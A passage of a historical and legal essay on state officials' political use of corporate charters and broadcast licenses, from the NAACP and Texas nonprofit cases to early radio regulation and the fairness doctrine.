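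The evidence is weaker for radical reformers than for labor. Bloch and Lamoreaux acknowledge that rejected applicants left few records and that abolitionist societies owned so little that many may never have applied for charters. Their searches in four Northern states found only two abolitionist charters, one for a school association and one for a church. That count doesn't show whether legislatures refused other abolitionist groups or those groups never applied. The thirteen years of refusals in New Hampshire are stronger evidence.

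Around the middle of the twentieth century, states dropped nearly all of these restrictions, and almost anyone could form a nonprofit corporation. After that, an official who wanted to stop a group had to take away its corporate rights.

### Opposite targets in Illinois and Alabama

In 1951 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the dissolution of the White Circle League of America, a Chicago group that campaigned to keep Black families out of white neighborhoods. The league's charter described its purpose as education about customs and social standards. The attorney general charged that it had instead broken Illinois criminal law by distributing literature that portrayed Black people as criminals and stirred up racial hatred. The court had just affirmed the conviction of one of the league's directors, Joseph Beauharnais.

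The league admitted distributing the literature but denied that it had the effect the state alleged, and claimed a constitutional right to publish. The judges ruled against the league without a trial. They considered free speech irrelevant because the league had accepted a charter for certain purposes and had gone beyond them. They cited the Sunday baseball case, among others, to show that a state could use quo warranto against conduct that was also a crime. They could have fined the league up to $25,000, but it could not pay a large fine, so they thought only dissolution would stop it.

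Illinois could fairly claim to be preventing real harm. In the years before the suit, Chicago mobs had attacked Black families who moved into white districts, and the league was encouraging the hatred behind those attacks. The court's reasoning is more worrying than the result, because if a group gives up its free speech defense by accepting a charter, a state can silence any incorporated group by reading its stated purposes narrowly.

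Bloch and Lamoreaux note that Southern states fighting desegregation tried to expel the NAACP, the country's leading civil rights organization, as an out-of-state corporation because it was chartered in New York. Kansas and Virginia had used the same method in the 1920s against the Ku Klux Klan, which was chartered in Georgia. Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued the NAACP in 1956, during the Montgomery bus boycott. His formal ground was that it had never registered to do business in the state. The NAACP had worked there since 1918 and believed the registration law did not cover it. Patterson also complained that it had supported the boycott and helped Black students seek admission to the University of Alabama.

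Before hearing the NAACP's side, a state judge ordered it to stop work and forbade it to take the steps needed to register. The judge then ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members and fined it $100,000 when it refused.

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fine. Justice Harlan reasoned that people are not free to associate if the state can expose them to their enemies. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats, and Alabama could not show that it needed the names to decide whether the association should have registered. The state's courts kept the ban in force anyway, and the case returned to the Supreme Court three more times. In 1964 the justices found that none of the state's charges could justify expelling the association. Harlan wrote that the case concerned the freedom of individuals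 to join together to advocate ideas, not a corporation's privilege of doing business in a state.

Illinois's judges had looked only at the corporation and its charter, while Harlan looked at the people who had joined. The White Circle League had admitted to publications that the courts of the time treated as criminal, whereas the NAACP had missed a filing that it offered to make. Few fair-minded officials would permanently expel an organization over a late filing, so the comparison with other offenders points strongly to political use. The NAACP won every time its case reached the Supreme Court, but it still could not operate in Alabama for eight years.

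### Annunciation House

Annunciation House is a Catholic charity that runs shelters for migrants in El Paso, Texas. On February 7, 2024, the office of the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded to examine its records. The law behind such demands is more than a century old. *AG Ken Paxton’s campaign against immigrant-serving groups gets boost from court rulings* (Klibanoff, 2026) traces it to the framers of the Texas constitution, who distrusted big business and wanted to hold banks and railroads to account. A company that refuses to open its records can lose the right to do business in the state, and its managers can face criminal charges.

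The statute required access "immediately". The shelter's lawyer asked for 30 days, and the attorney general's office allowed 24 hours. The shelter sued the next day, and a judge temporarily blocked the demand. Attorney General Paxton then asked the court for permission to file a quo warranto suit to revoke the shelter's charter.

Paxton accused Annunciation House of harboring people who were in the country illegally, which is a crime in Texas, and of running a "stash house", where smugglers hide migrants. He claimed to have evidence that it did so systematically. If that was true, the suit had good precedents, because a corporation that regularly hid people from the police would have had a weaker claim to its charter than a company that sold dyed margarine.

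The shelter denied hiding anyone. Its director, Ruben Garcia, said it served migrants whom federal immigration officers had already processed and released (Ramirez, 2026, *After nearly 3 years, AG Ken Paxton drops fight to shut down*). The shelter also argued that the records law was unconstitutional because it gave a company no chance to go to a judge before complying, and that closing a religious charity would violate the state's Religious Freedom Restoration Act.

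In July 2024 Judge Francisco Dominguez of El Paso ruled for the shelter on almost every point. *Paxton Waves White Flag, Drops Politically-Motivated Lawsuits Against Immigrant Advocacy Groups* (Ortiz, 2026), an advocacy newsletter article, quotes the judge's finding that the records demand was "a pretext to justify its harassment" of the shelter's staff and guests.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision on May 30, 2025. It decided only whether the attorney general could file the lawsuit, not whether the shelter had harbored anyone. The court's *Case Summaries* (2025) explain that a judge can refuse to let a quo warranto suit begin only if it has no legal basis on its face, and that Paxton had met his burden by plausibly alleging a crime. But Courthouse News' *Texas high court revives AG bid to shutter migrant charity* (2025) reports that the justices read the harboring law narrowly,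 to cover people who actively conceal migrants from the police but not those who only shelter them. The court left the religious freedom claim for later proceedings.

Dominguez had also read the statutes to let the state close a corporation over a crime only after a felony conviction. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this reading. The state constitution lets the attorney general seek forfeiture whenever "sufficient cause exists", unless the law expressly directs otherwise, and the justices held that legislators can narrow that power only in unmistakable terms. Requiring a conviction would have been a strong safeguard, but the legislature had not clearly written that the requirement limited the attorney general's broader power.

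The court sided with the shelter in part on the records demand. It held that "immediately" could not mean instantly, and that anyone who receives a demand can ask a judge to review it before complying. But it also reminded Dominguez to presume that the attorney general was acting in good faith. Courts commonly presume this of other branches of government. In a case like this one, though, political use differs from ordinary enforcement largely in motive, so the presumption makes it hard for a judge to stop a suit early for being politically motivated.

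### The other Texas suits

According to Klibanoff, Paxton had investigated at least a dozen organizations in this way by July 2026, and at least ten of the demands had gone to nonprofits that serve immigrants. Paxton had not yet proved any of the allegations in court, and no group had lost its charter.

One of the targets was FIEL, a Houston group that advises immigrant families and students. Paxton sued in July 2024 to end its charter, alleging that its public statements on immigration policy broke the rules for tax-exempt nonprofits and its own promise to stay out of politics. The argument resembles the one that defeated the White Circle League, except that nobody had alleged that FIEL's statements were criminal. In MALDEF's *TEXAS DROPS LAWSUIT SEEKING TO SHUT DOWN HOUSTON NONPROFIT* (2026), FIEL's lawyers describe the suit as retaliation for the group's advocacy. A trial judge stopped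 the case, but an appeals court revived it in October 2025. It held that, at that stage, judges "must accept as true the allegations in the State's petition" and the state did not need to support them with evidence.

Jolt, which registers Latino voters, came under investigation after a Fox News host claimed that it was signing up people who were in the country illegally. Local election officials quickly refuted the claim. Paxton demanded Jolt's records anyway, withdrew the demand when Jolt sued, and in June 2026 asked another court to revoke its charter.

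Spirit AeroSystems, which made parts for the Boeing 737 Max, was the target most like the law's original ones. Paxton asked for records on manufacturing defects, a reasonable subject after two fatal crashes, and on the company's diversity programs. When Spirit challenged the law in federal court, his lawyers argued that "immediately" meant within a reasonable time, though they had insisted on the literal meaning against Annunciation House. Federal appeals judge Stephen Higginson asked what authority let the attorney general "play with the litigants like that", but his court later accepted the law as the Texas Supreme Court had reinterpreted it.

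Nonprofits are corporations and can commit crimes, so applying a law about corporations to them is not in itself drift. The choice of targets and the shifting meaning of "immediately" are stronger evidence of drift. Randall Erben, a law professor who once worked for the state's Republican governor, told Klibanoff that none of the demands seemed to have started with a consumer complaint, and that Paxton had "stretched these tools beyond recognition". The suits look like political use, although the only judge to make such a finding had his ruling reversed.

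### The cost of being sued

A suit can do a group great harm even if the group keeps its charter. The attorney general's lawyers are already on the state's payroll and, after the FIEL ruling, can sue without evidence. The group must hire its own lawyers, explain itself to donors, and perhaps wait years for a judge to examine the facts. Powered by People, a voter registration group founded by the Democratic politician Beto O'Rourke, spent more than $400,000 on its defense. Lawyers for Spirit, a large manufacturer, asked for almost $600,000 in fees for the period before the appeal, an amount that a shelter could afford much less easily.

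Jolt told a federal court that the fight had cost it staff and donors. It normally registers about 12,000 voters in a year without major elections. By July 2026 it had registered only 3,500, well short of the roughly 6,000 it would normally register in half a year. These figures come from Jolt, which had an interest in showing damage. But Paxton had announced that any group trying to register people in the country illegally "must be completely crushed", and a long suit could do much to achieve that without a verdict.

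On November 3, 2026, Paxton lost a race for the US Senate, and a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, won the election to succeed him as attorney general. Six days later, Paxton's office dropped the Annunciation House and FIEL cases "with prejudice", which bars the state from bringing the same claims again. Focal News' *Paxton Drops CAIR Terror Designation Suit, Trans Care Cases, ActBlue and NCAA* (2026) reports that he also dropped the Jolt case. Johnson plans to review all of Paxton's suits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026).

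Paxton may have expected Johnson to drop the cases anyway, but that would not explain why Paxton gave up the claims permanently. It is hard to see why an official who believed a charity was smuggling people would do that, though the dismissal does not establish what happened at the shelter. The Texas Supreme Court's ruling still stands, so Johnson and every later attorney general will have the same power. Ruben Garcia told Ramirez that he now wants the legislature to find "a way to prevent this from happening".

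## Radio licenses and the public interest, 1927 to 1943

In the late 1920s, federal officials could close a radio station more easily than an attorney general can take away a charter. The attorney general has to sue and persuade a judge, but a radio license expired every few months, and the owner then had to show that the station deserved another.

### Interference and the Radio Act of 1927

Two stations on the same frequency can spoil each other's reception even when hundreds of miles apart. The Radio Act of 1912 required a license for every transmitter, but Congress wrote it for ships and telegraph messages and gave the licensing official very little discretion. Broadcasting to the public began in 1920, and by early 1923 about 576 stations had licenses, according to *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1968).

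Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, tried to keep stations from interfering with one another by assigning frequencies and hours. In 1923 an appeals court ruled that he had to license every applicant who met the law's terms. In 1926, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts, a federal court in Illinois ruled that he could not add conditions of his own. The acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed that July. Stations then changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased, and 200 new ones soon went on the air.

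Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927. The act created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, with no more than three members from one party, and required it to grant or renew a license if this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A license could last up to three years but gave no ownership of a frequency, and every applicant had to sign away any claim to one.

Kahn traces the phrase to public utility law. Brotman (2017), in *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation*, repeats a story that the act's drafters could not agree on a standard until a young lawyer, on loan to the Senate from the Interstate Commerce Commission, proposed the words his own agency used. In railroad law, the words applied to a fairly narrow question, such as whether a district needed another line. The radio commission had more applicants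 than frequencies, and the words did little to help it choose among the applicants.

The legislative history does not show why Congress left the phrase undefined, but a compromise seems likely. Religious, educational and labor groups wanted broadcasters to sell airtime to anyone who asked, as a telephone company carries anyone's calls. Commercial broadcasters wanted to control their own programs. Congress gave them that control on condition that they serve the public, and each side could hope that the commission would interpret the condition in that side's favor. The Federal Radio Commission (1928) gave a more practical reason. The phrase applied to ships, aircraft and amateurs as well as broadcasters, and the commission thought it "manifestly impossible" to foresee every case in a definition.

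In section 29 of the act, Congress also denied the commission any power of censorship. According to an account in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1939), the people who demanded this provision thought the commission would have no such power anyway but wanted an explicit ban. The ban was hard to reconcile with the licensing test. A station's service consists of its programs and the quality of its signal, so the commission could hardly compare two stations without judging what they broadcast.

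Interference was the main reason for the act, but officials had also been thinking about morals. In a 1924 conference speech published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Hoover said that the government could keep harmful printed matter out of the home but that "we must double-guard the radio". Because the idea of some supervision of programs predated the vote in Congress, drift is harder to identify here than in the Sunday baseball case.

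### The 1928 reallocation

The Federal Radio Commission, created in 1927, began with 732 stations and 90 channels for them. Its first reallocation reduced interference in the big cities, but rural listeners still heard whistles from stations that shared a frequency. In March 1928 Congress made the job harder with the Davis amendment, which required equal broadcasting facilities for five zones of the country.

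The commission issued General Order 32 in May 1928 to find out which stations were worth keeping. The order required 164 stations, 91 of them in the overcrowded Midwest, to show that they served the public interest. Of these, 81 received no penalty. The commission reduced the power of 12, put 4 on probation and kept 5 through mergers. The other 62 lost their licenses, though 32 of those had defaulted and 4 had given up voluntarily.

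Many of the commission's reasons were hard to dispute. WTRL in New Jersey kept its transmitter in a room used for raising dogs and charging batteries, and a radio inspector tried several times to pick up its signal but never could. Other reasons involved taste. WCRW in Chicago filled 75 percent of its hours with phonograph records, mixed with advertisements that quoted prices, and the commission cut its power from 500 watts to 100. The commission reasoned that people in cities could buy records and that a scarce channel ought to carry something they could not get elsewhere.

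Some stations complained that the commission had not told them what they were accused of. The commission replied that it was not accusing them of anything. The stations were applying to renew their licenses, so each had to prove that renewal would serve the public interest. The commission could therefore refuse a renewal without showing that the station had done any harm.

General Order 40 followed on August 30. It set aside 40 "cleared" channels, eight for each zone, for powerful stations that distant rural listeners could hear without interference. Another 35 went to regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, usually two or three to a channel. Six of the remaining 15 went to small local stations. One commissioner, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan because he thought that Congress wanted gradual change and that the plan gave some stations too much power.

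The commission estimated that the new plan, which took effect in November, made excellent reception possible on 80 percent of the channels, and it received far fewer complaints than it had expected. On interference, the open-ended mandate worked as Congress wanted. Congress could not have written a workable table of frequencies into the statute, and the commission revised its own several times on the advice of engineers. But through the plan, the commission also decided who could speak to the whole country, giving cleared channels to stations "so equipped and financed" that they could cover a large territory.

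### General stations and "propaganda" stations

In 1928 the commission was still tolerant of stations that promoted a cause. It renewed the license of WEVD in New York, named for the Socialist leader Eugene V. Debs, though the commissioners admitted that some of them would not approve of the station's doctrines. They also promised not to penalize any station that was "the mouthpiece of a substantial political or religious minority". They wrote that the constitutional guarantee of free speech covered political and religious opinion and criticism of public officials, but not private quarrels or entertainment.

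A year later, the commission took a different approach in the Great Lakes case, in which three Chicago-area stations were competing for better assignments. The Federal Radio Commission (1929) told the appeals court that the station with the better service should win, or the one with the longer record of service if their merit was equal. It judged service from the listener's point of view, comparing a station to an electric company, which may buy its coal from anyone as long as the light is good. A station therefore did not have to carry every speaker, but it owed all its listeners a "well-rounded program" of music, religion, education, news and public discussion.

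On this reasoning, a station devoted to one creed failed to serve everyone who did not share it, and there were too few channels to give every creed a station. The commission called such broadcasters "propaganda stations", but said it did not mean the term as an insult. It would not have given any new one exclusive use of a cleared channel. Existing ones could stay on the air, but on worse frequencies or for fewer hours.

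Advertising was also a private use of the airwaves, and the commission anticipated this objection. It answered that advertising paid for everything else and that listeners could recognize an advertisement, whereas propaganda was difficult to recognize. The first point was true of American radio at the time, but the second is doubtful, since few people would have mistaken a union's station for a neutral one. The appeals court reversed the decision in *Great Lakes Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1930) on other grounds, which left the commission's reasoning in place.

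The Chicago Federation of Labor, which owned WCFL, asked for a better assignment and argued that its members were numerous enough to deserve a frequency. The commission refused, pointing out that the country's nearly five million Masons and about as many Odd Fellows could make the same demand. It concluded that there was "no place for a station catering to any group". WCFL stayed on the air with its existing assignment.

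The commission was right that it could not give every group a channel. But it had announced in 1928 that a station offering something its neighbors did not should get extra consideration. Chicago had about 15 stations of 5,000 watts or more, so another general station would probably have added less variety than a stronger labor station.

The number of stations run by colleges and universities fell from 95 in 1927 to less than half that in 1930, according to the media historian Robert McChesney. Many colleges were short of money, so the commission was not responsible for every loss. In August 1928 it ruled on four stations run by schools. It closed one that had raised its power from 50 watts to 1,500 during the chaos of 1926 and another that was not using its transmitter, and it renewed the licenses of Carthage College and a junior high school in Norfolk, Virginia. *Radio Commission Defends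 Nebraska* (Education by Radio, 1932) reports that the commission protected Nebraska Wesleyan University's station from a commercial rival in Omaha that year.

The preference for general audiences hurt people outside the majority most. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the commission rejected a 1930 station application from the *Kansas City American*, a Black-owned newspaper, because the station would not serve the "general population". The article also says that two Chicago stations with Polish and German audiences lost their frequency to an Indiana station praised for teaching American ideals. That case is less clear, because when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1933, an important ground was that Indiana had less than its quota under the Davis amendment and Illinois had more.

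### Brinkley's medical question box

John Brinkley owned a hospital and controlled a 5,000-watt radio station, KFKB, in Milford, Kansas. He also ran an association of druggists who sold his medicines by number rather than name. Three times a day, on a program called the "medical question box", he read letters from listeners he had never met, diagnosed their illnesses and told them what to buy. On April 1, 1930, he prescribed for 44 people and recommended his own medicines to 34 of them. He diagnosed one patient with gallstones, corrected himself to kidney stones, and prescribed three numbered medicines and a lot of water.

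From February to April 1930, the station took in $37,901, more than 90 percent of it from the hospital and the druggists. After a three-day hearing, the commission refused to renew the license on the grounds that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station only for his own benefit.

The appeals court affirmed the refusal in 1931. It placed the burden of proof on the station and accepted the commission's findings because they were not "manifestly against the evidence". The station argued that the refusal was censorship, but the judges defined censorship as examining material before its release. They quoted the Gospel of Matthew, "by their fruits ye shall know them", in support of the commission's review, which had covered only what the station had already broadcast.

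The danger to patients was obvious, and the commission had Brinkley's own words as evidence, although the opinion names no patient whom the medicines injured. The finding about private benefit is weaker. In 1928 the commission had renewed the licenses of stations owned by a hardware company, a furniture company and the Illinois Stock Medicine Broadcasting Corporation, which presumably also used them to promote sales. The judges did not need this second ground, but they endorsed it and added that there was "no room in the broadcast band for every business or school of thought", even though nobody had objected to Brinkley's school of thought.

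### Shuler's attacks on officials and churches

Robert Shuler, the minister of Trinity Methodist Church in Los Angeles, controlled its station, KGEF, which broadcast 23¼ hours a week. He used it to attack city officials and organizations (Orbison, 1975, *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF*). When the license came up for renewal, many local people protested, and the commission's examiner heard ninety witnesses in January 1931. The examiner recommended renewal, but the full commission overruled him that November.

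The court that had ruled against Brinkley affirmed this decision in November 1932. Judge Groner listed what Shuler had done:

- He had tried to influence pending trials, for which courts had convicted him of contempt.
- He had announced that he would expose an unnamed man unless someone gave a hundred dollars, and several people paid.
- He had accused judges of immoral acts and called the city's labor temple a bootlegging and gambling joint, without offering evidence.
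- He had talked about pimps and prostitutes, spoken slightingly of Jews and repeatedly attacked the Catholic Church.

Shuler's contempt of court and demand for money were serious, and the judges could have based a narrower decision on them alone. His accusations may have been slander, for which the victims could have sued. But the judges grouped all of this with offending "the religious susceptibilities of thousands" and inspiring "political distrust and civic discord", and a great deal of ordinary political speech does both. One of the commission's own reasons had been that Shuler's broadcasts were sensational rather than instructive.

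On free speech, Groner reasoned that Shuler could still say whatever he liked, just not on a government-licensed frequency. He cited *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut a newspaper for having published scandal. That decision seems to help Shuler, whose station the government had also shut for its past broadcasts. But Groner argued that frequencies were a scarce channel of commerce, so Congress could regulate them for the public good and nobody had a right to keep one.

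The scarcity of frequencies justifies choosing between applicants, but it is a weaker reason for silencing a speaker because of his opinions, since whoever takes over the frequency will have opinions too. It also doesn't explain why the commission had treated earlier offenders more gently. In 1928 it had found the owners of two stations in Erie, Pennsylvania, accusing each other of perjury, libel and slander on the air. One of them had spent a night in jail over the quarrel, and the commission gave his station 30 days' probation. Shuler's record was worse, but the commission didn't give him a probationary period.

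The refusal to renew the license looks partly like moralism and partly like ordinary enforcement. The case for political use is weaker, because the commissioners in Washington had no known stake in Los Angeles politics, although Shuler's targets could use the renewal hearing against him. Shuler's lawyer, Louis Caldwell, had been the commission's general counsel when it promised to tolerate minority opinion. According to Broadcasting's *Counsel Asks Writ Of Supreme Court In Shuler Appeal* (1931), Caldwell took questions of free speech, censorship and property to the Supreme Court before the lower courts had finished with the case. The justices declined to hear it in 1933.

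### *NBC v. United States*

In 1934 Congress replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the public interest standard, still without defining it. In the *Pottsville* case of 1940, the Supreme Court called the standard "a supple instrument for the exercise of discretion". But two months later, in *Sanders Brothers*, it suggested that the FCC had no supervisory control over programs or business policy.

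The national networks NBC and CBS had contracts that kept affiliated stations from using other networks' programs and gave the network a claim on the stations' best hours. In 1941 the FCC announced that it would not license stations with such contracts. The networks sued, arguing that the FCC was exceeding its powers, that "public interest" was too vague to be a lawful grant of authority, and that the rules violated free speech.

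The networks lost in 1943 by five votes to two. Brotman explains that the Supreme Court relied on the scarcity of frequencies and defined the public interest as the listeners' interest in "the larger and more effective use of radio". Justice Frankfurter wrote that the FCC's job was to decide what the radio traffic consisted of as well as to direct it. But he also wrote that Congress had not authorized the FCC to choose among applicants on the basis of their political, economic or social views. He did not say how a court would detect such a choice if the FCC described it as a judgment about service. The FCC's later rules on program content relied on his broad description of its job.

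### Who gained

*Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (McChesney, 1993) argues that commercial broadcasters won over the regulator and defeated a reform movement of educators, unions and churches. The Great Lakes statement supports this, because in it the commission excused advertising but penalized stations that promoted causes. In 1931 *Education by Radio*, the bulletin of an educators' committee, protested that the broadcasters' and manufacturers' associations opposed reserving any channels for schools and colleges. The networks' unequal shares of the airwaves did not get a formal hearing until May 1932 (Heinl Report, *Right of Chains to Radio Waves in West Argued*, 1932). NBC arranged to lease WENR, the Great Lakes company's 50,000-watt station (Radio Doings, *NBC Moves to Acquire Station WENR*).

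The best evidence for McChesney may be the FCC's treatment of KIEV, a small station in Glendale, California. KIEV had won its license by promising to give a third of its time to educational and semi-educational programs. In December 1938, inspectors recorded 36 hours of its broadcasts and found only 23 minutes that were not records or commercials. The FCC still renewed the license in 1940, with "some reluctance". Shuler, by contrast, had lost his license even though an examiner wanted to keep him on the air.

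Other facts fit McChesney's account poorly. The commission cut WCRW's power partly because of its advertising, and in 1928 it tried to stop nearby stations from duplicating network programs, until listeners protested. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court held that harm to an existing station's profits was not in itself a reason to refuse a competitor. The 1941 network rules are the hardest to reconcile with his account, since a captured agency is unlikely to have fought the industry's two most powerful firms all the way to the Supreme Court. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this was at most weak capture, because listeners were still much better off than in 1926.

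In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), the economist Thomas Hazlett described a trade of favors. Established stations wanted protection from newcomers, politicians wanted influence over a powerful medium, and the vague public interest standard gave both groups what they wanted. Hazlett pointed out that courts had already begun to solve the interference problem. In November 1926, a Chicago judge ordered a station to move away from the frequency that the *Chicago Tribune*'s station had used first. The next month, a requirement that licensees waive any claim to a frequency became law. Congress had passed it in July, so it was not a response to the Chicago ruling, but it shows that legislators wanted to prevent private ownership of the airwaves.

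The commission's preference for the station with the longer record also helped established owners. The Davis amendment let members of Congress win facilities for their own regions. The Senate also had leverage over the commission because, for several months in the winter of 1927 to 1928, it had confirmed only one living commissioner. It confirmed the other four two days after the amendment became law. In the summer of 1928, the commission quadrupled the power of a station in Superior, Wisconsin, so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his vacation home. The Heinl Report (1934) repeated gossip that one commissioner lost his post over allegations that he had switched his vote to favor a station in Peoria.

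One piece of evidence against Hazlett's account is that 62 existing stations, including one of 5,000 watts, lost their licenses in 1928. However, most were small and some had opened during the chaos of 1926, so the older and richer stations probably gained from their removal. Hazlett's account better explains the law of 1927, and McChesney's better explains why advertisers did so well under it, but neither predicts the network rules.

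In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Ronald Coase asked whether the government needed to choose broadcasters at all. He observed that land and steel are scarce too, and that markets allocate them by price. If the law defined a right to transmit without interference, owners could buy and sell it, and it would tend to go to whoever valued it most. The Chicago ruling suggests that judges could at least have begun to define such a right. The later sale of frequencies for mobile phones, which the Cato Institute says raised nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars, shows that such rights can work. It is less certain that they would have worked in 1927, when signals from one city ruined reception several states away and engineers were still learning why.

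With property rights in their frequencies, the labor and college stations might still have sold out to richer buyers, but no official could have threatened them at renewal time. Brinkley, who was earning enough to buy a frequency, would have had the same protection. Kansas would have had to use its laws on medicine and fraud to stop him, and Shuler's victims would have had to sue.

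## Political and moral control of broadcasters, from the fairness doctrine to ABC

In its 1943 ruling against the networks, the Supreme Court let the FCC influence what stations broadcast as well as which frequencies they used. The FCC applied that power to political debate in 1949, when it adopted the fairness doctrine. The doctrine required every station to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity on the air.

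Stations could still choose the issues, the speakers and the format, and they could answer one program with another the following week. The FCC added stricter duties in the 1960s. If a sponsor paid to present one side of an issue and nobody would pay for the other, the station had to air the other side for free. If a speaker attacked someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue, the station had to notify the target and offer time for a reply.

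The attack rule reached the Supreme Court because of a broadcast in November 1964 on WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. Billy James Hargis, a conservative preacher, attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for time to reply. The station refused to give him time without charge, and the FCC ordered it to do so.

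The justices unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice White reasoned, as the court had in 1943, from the scarcity of frequencies, and concluded that the government could make license holders share theirs. He put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. The industry had warned that stations would avoid controversy rather than give away airtime. White thought this speculative but said the court could reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage.

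### Complaints as a political weapon

The justices did not know how Cook's complaint had come about. Fred Friendly, a former head of CBS News, told that story in a 1975 magazine article. *Camelot and misuse of the public interest*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, summarizes his account. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that conservative radio commentators would turn the Senate against a treaty with the Soviet Union banning most nuclear tests. His strategists monitored the programs and prompted the treaty's supporters to demand time to reply.

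After the Senate ratified the treaty, the White House and the Democratic National Committee used the same method for party purposes. They encouraged people the commentators had attacked to request airtime, which produced more than 500 replies. In 1964 the committee raised about $200,000 to help President Johnson against Goldwater, and the organizers credited the effort with 1,700 free broadcasts. One consultant told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Cook's complaint grew out of this campaign.

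The historian Paul Matzko, in *The Radio Right* (2020), adds that the administration had tax officials audit conservative broadcasters, and he considers the effort one of the most successful acts of government censorship in modern American history. Inserra (2026), in the Cato Institute paper *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*, says the effort helped drive hundreds of conservative broadcasters off the air. The motive is well documented, but the size of the effect is less certain. Much of the evidence comes from organizers describing their own success, and a station might have dropped a preacher because he had stopped paying for airtime.

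The campaign was still political use of the mandate, even though many of the targeted programs were one-sided and individual complaints could be valid under the doctrine. The organizers chose whom to complain about by party, and they wanted to make the programs too costly to carry, whereas the FCC had adopted the doctrine to get more views on the air. The FCC did not need to take part in the plan. It only had to handle each complaint as usual, and the station then paid for the lawyers and the lost airtime.

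The FCC's heaviest penalty was the loss of a license, and only one station lost its license over the fairness doctrine. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the license of WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station run by the followers of Carl McIntire, another conservative preacher. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, partly because the owners had misled the FCC about the programs they intended to broadcast.

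Republicans used the licensing power too. Inserra reports that officials in Richard Nixon's White House pressed the three television networks over their coverage and came away satisfied, and that one official reported "ABC will do anything we want". On September 15, 1972, as the *Washington Post* investigated the Watergate burglary, Nixon told aides in a recorded conversation that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" and noted that its owners had a television license to renew.

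Within months, four groups challenged the licenses of the Post company's stations in Jacksonville and Miami. Some of the challengers had ties to Nixon or his campaign, but while the recording proves what Nixon wanted, it doesn't prove that the White House recruited them. At the time, a rival could apply for an existing station's license, so the owner had to defend its record against the rival's promises. The company kept both stations, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in her memoir, *Personal History* (1997), that the defense took two and a half years and cost more than a million dollars.

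### WLBT

The same public interest standard was also used to remove a segregationist broadcaster. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, served an area that was about 45 percent Black. In 1955 it cut off a network program on race relations featuring an NAACP lawyer and put up a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". It later promoted segregation on the air and refused to let opponents answer.

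In 1964 the communications office of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, monitored a week of WLBT's programs. It joined two Black residents of Mississippi in petitioning the FCC not to renew the station's license. The FCC replied that only competitors and stations suffering interference, not viewers, had a legal right to take part in a license case. It renewed the license for one year on condition that the station improve.

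Judge Warren Burger, later U.S. chief justice, wrote the 1966 appeals court decision that gave viewers the right to object. The FCC then held a hearing, put most of the burden of proof on the petitioners and renewed the license for three years. In 1969 the appeals court canceled the renewal and called the FCC's handling of the case "beyond repair". A nonprofit group with Black and white directors took over the station in 1971 and soon hired one of the country's first Black television managers.

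The petitioners had a strong case on both the law's purpose and the harm to viewers. Congress had required stations to serve the public in their area, and WLBT had kept information about a major public issue from its viewers and excluded nearly half of them from the discussion. But the FCC twice tried to let the station's owner keep the license. The mandate worked because outsiders could gather evidence, force a hearing and appeal to independent judges.

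The ruling also gave rights to people with narrower motives, such as party activists and commercial rivals. They can file petitions as easily as a church can, and even a failed petition costs the broadcaster money.

### The repeal of the fairness doctrine

By 1970 the FCC was receiving more than 60,000 fairness complaints a year, according to Inserra. In 1985 it concluded that the fairness doctrine was discouraging stations from covering controversial issues, as broadcasters had warned in *Red Lion*. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

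The fairness doctrine had supporters and opponents in both parties, and some conservative campaigners, such as Phyllis Schlafly, defended it as their best means of answering the networks. Its repeal could still look like capture because the broadcasting industry wanted it, but what happened to public debate afterwards is a better test.

*Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), by Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa, compared the formats of American radio stations before and after the doctrine's repeal. The share of AM stations devoted to news, talk or public affairs rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. If the doctrine had been protecting such programs, the share should have fallen.

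The timing fits the claim that the doctrine suppressed talk about public issues, but AM stations had other reasons to change. They were losing their music audience to FM, which sounded better, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a national talk show. Formats are also a poor measure of balance, because a station could broadcast politics all day from one point of view. The study is good evidence that repeal did not reduce the amount of political programming, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase repeal caused.

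### Indecency

Officials also used broadcast regulation to enforce moral standards. The Radio Act of 1927 prohibited "obscene, indecent, or profane language" on the air, and the ban remains in federal criminal law. Enforcing this explicit ban was not in itself drift, but Congress did not define "indecent", and the FCC's interpretation of the word changed a great deal.

The leading case on broadcast indecency began one afternoon in October 1973, when WBAI, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation, played a George Carlin monologue about words that nobody could say on the air. One man complained to the FCC that he had heard it in the car with his young son. The FCC defined indecency as patently offensive descriptions of sexual or excretory activities or organs at times when children were likely to be listening. It put the complaint in the station's license file, where it could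 count against renewal, but did not impose a fine.

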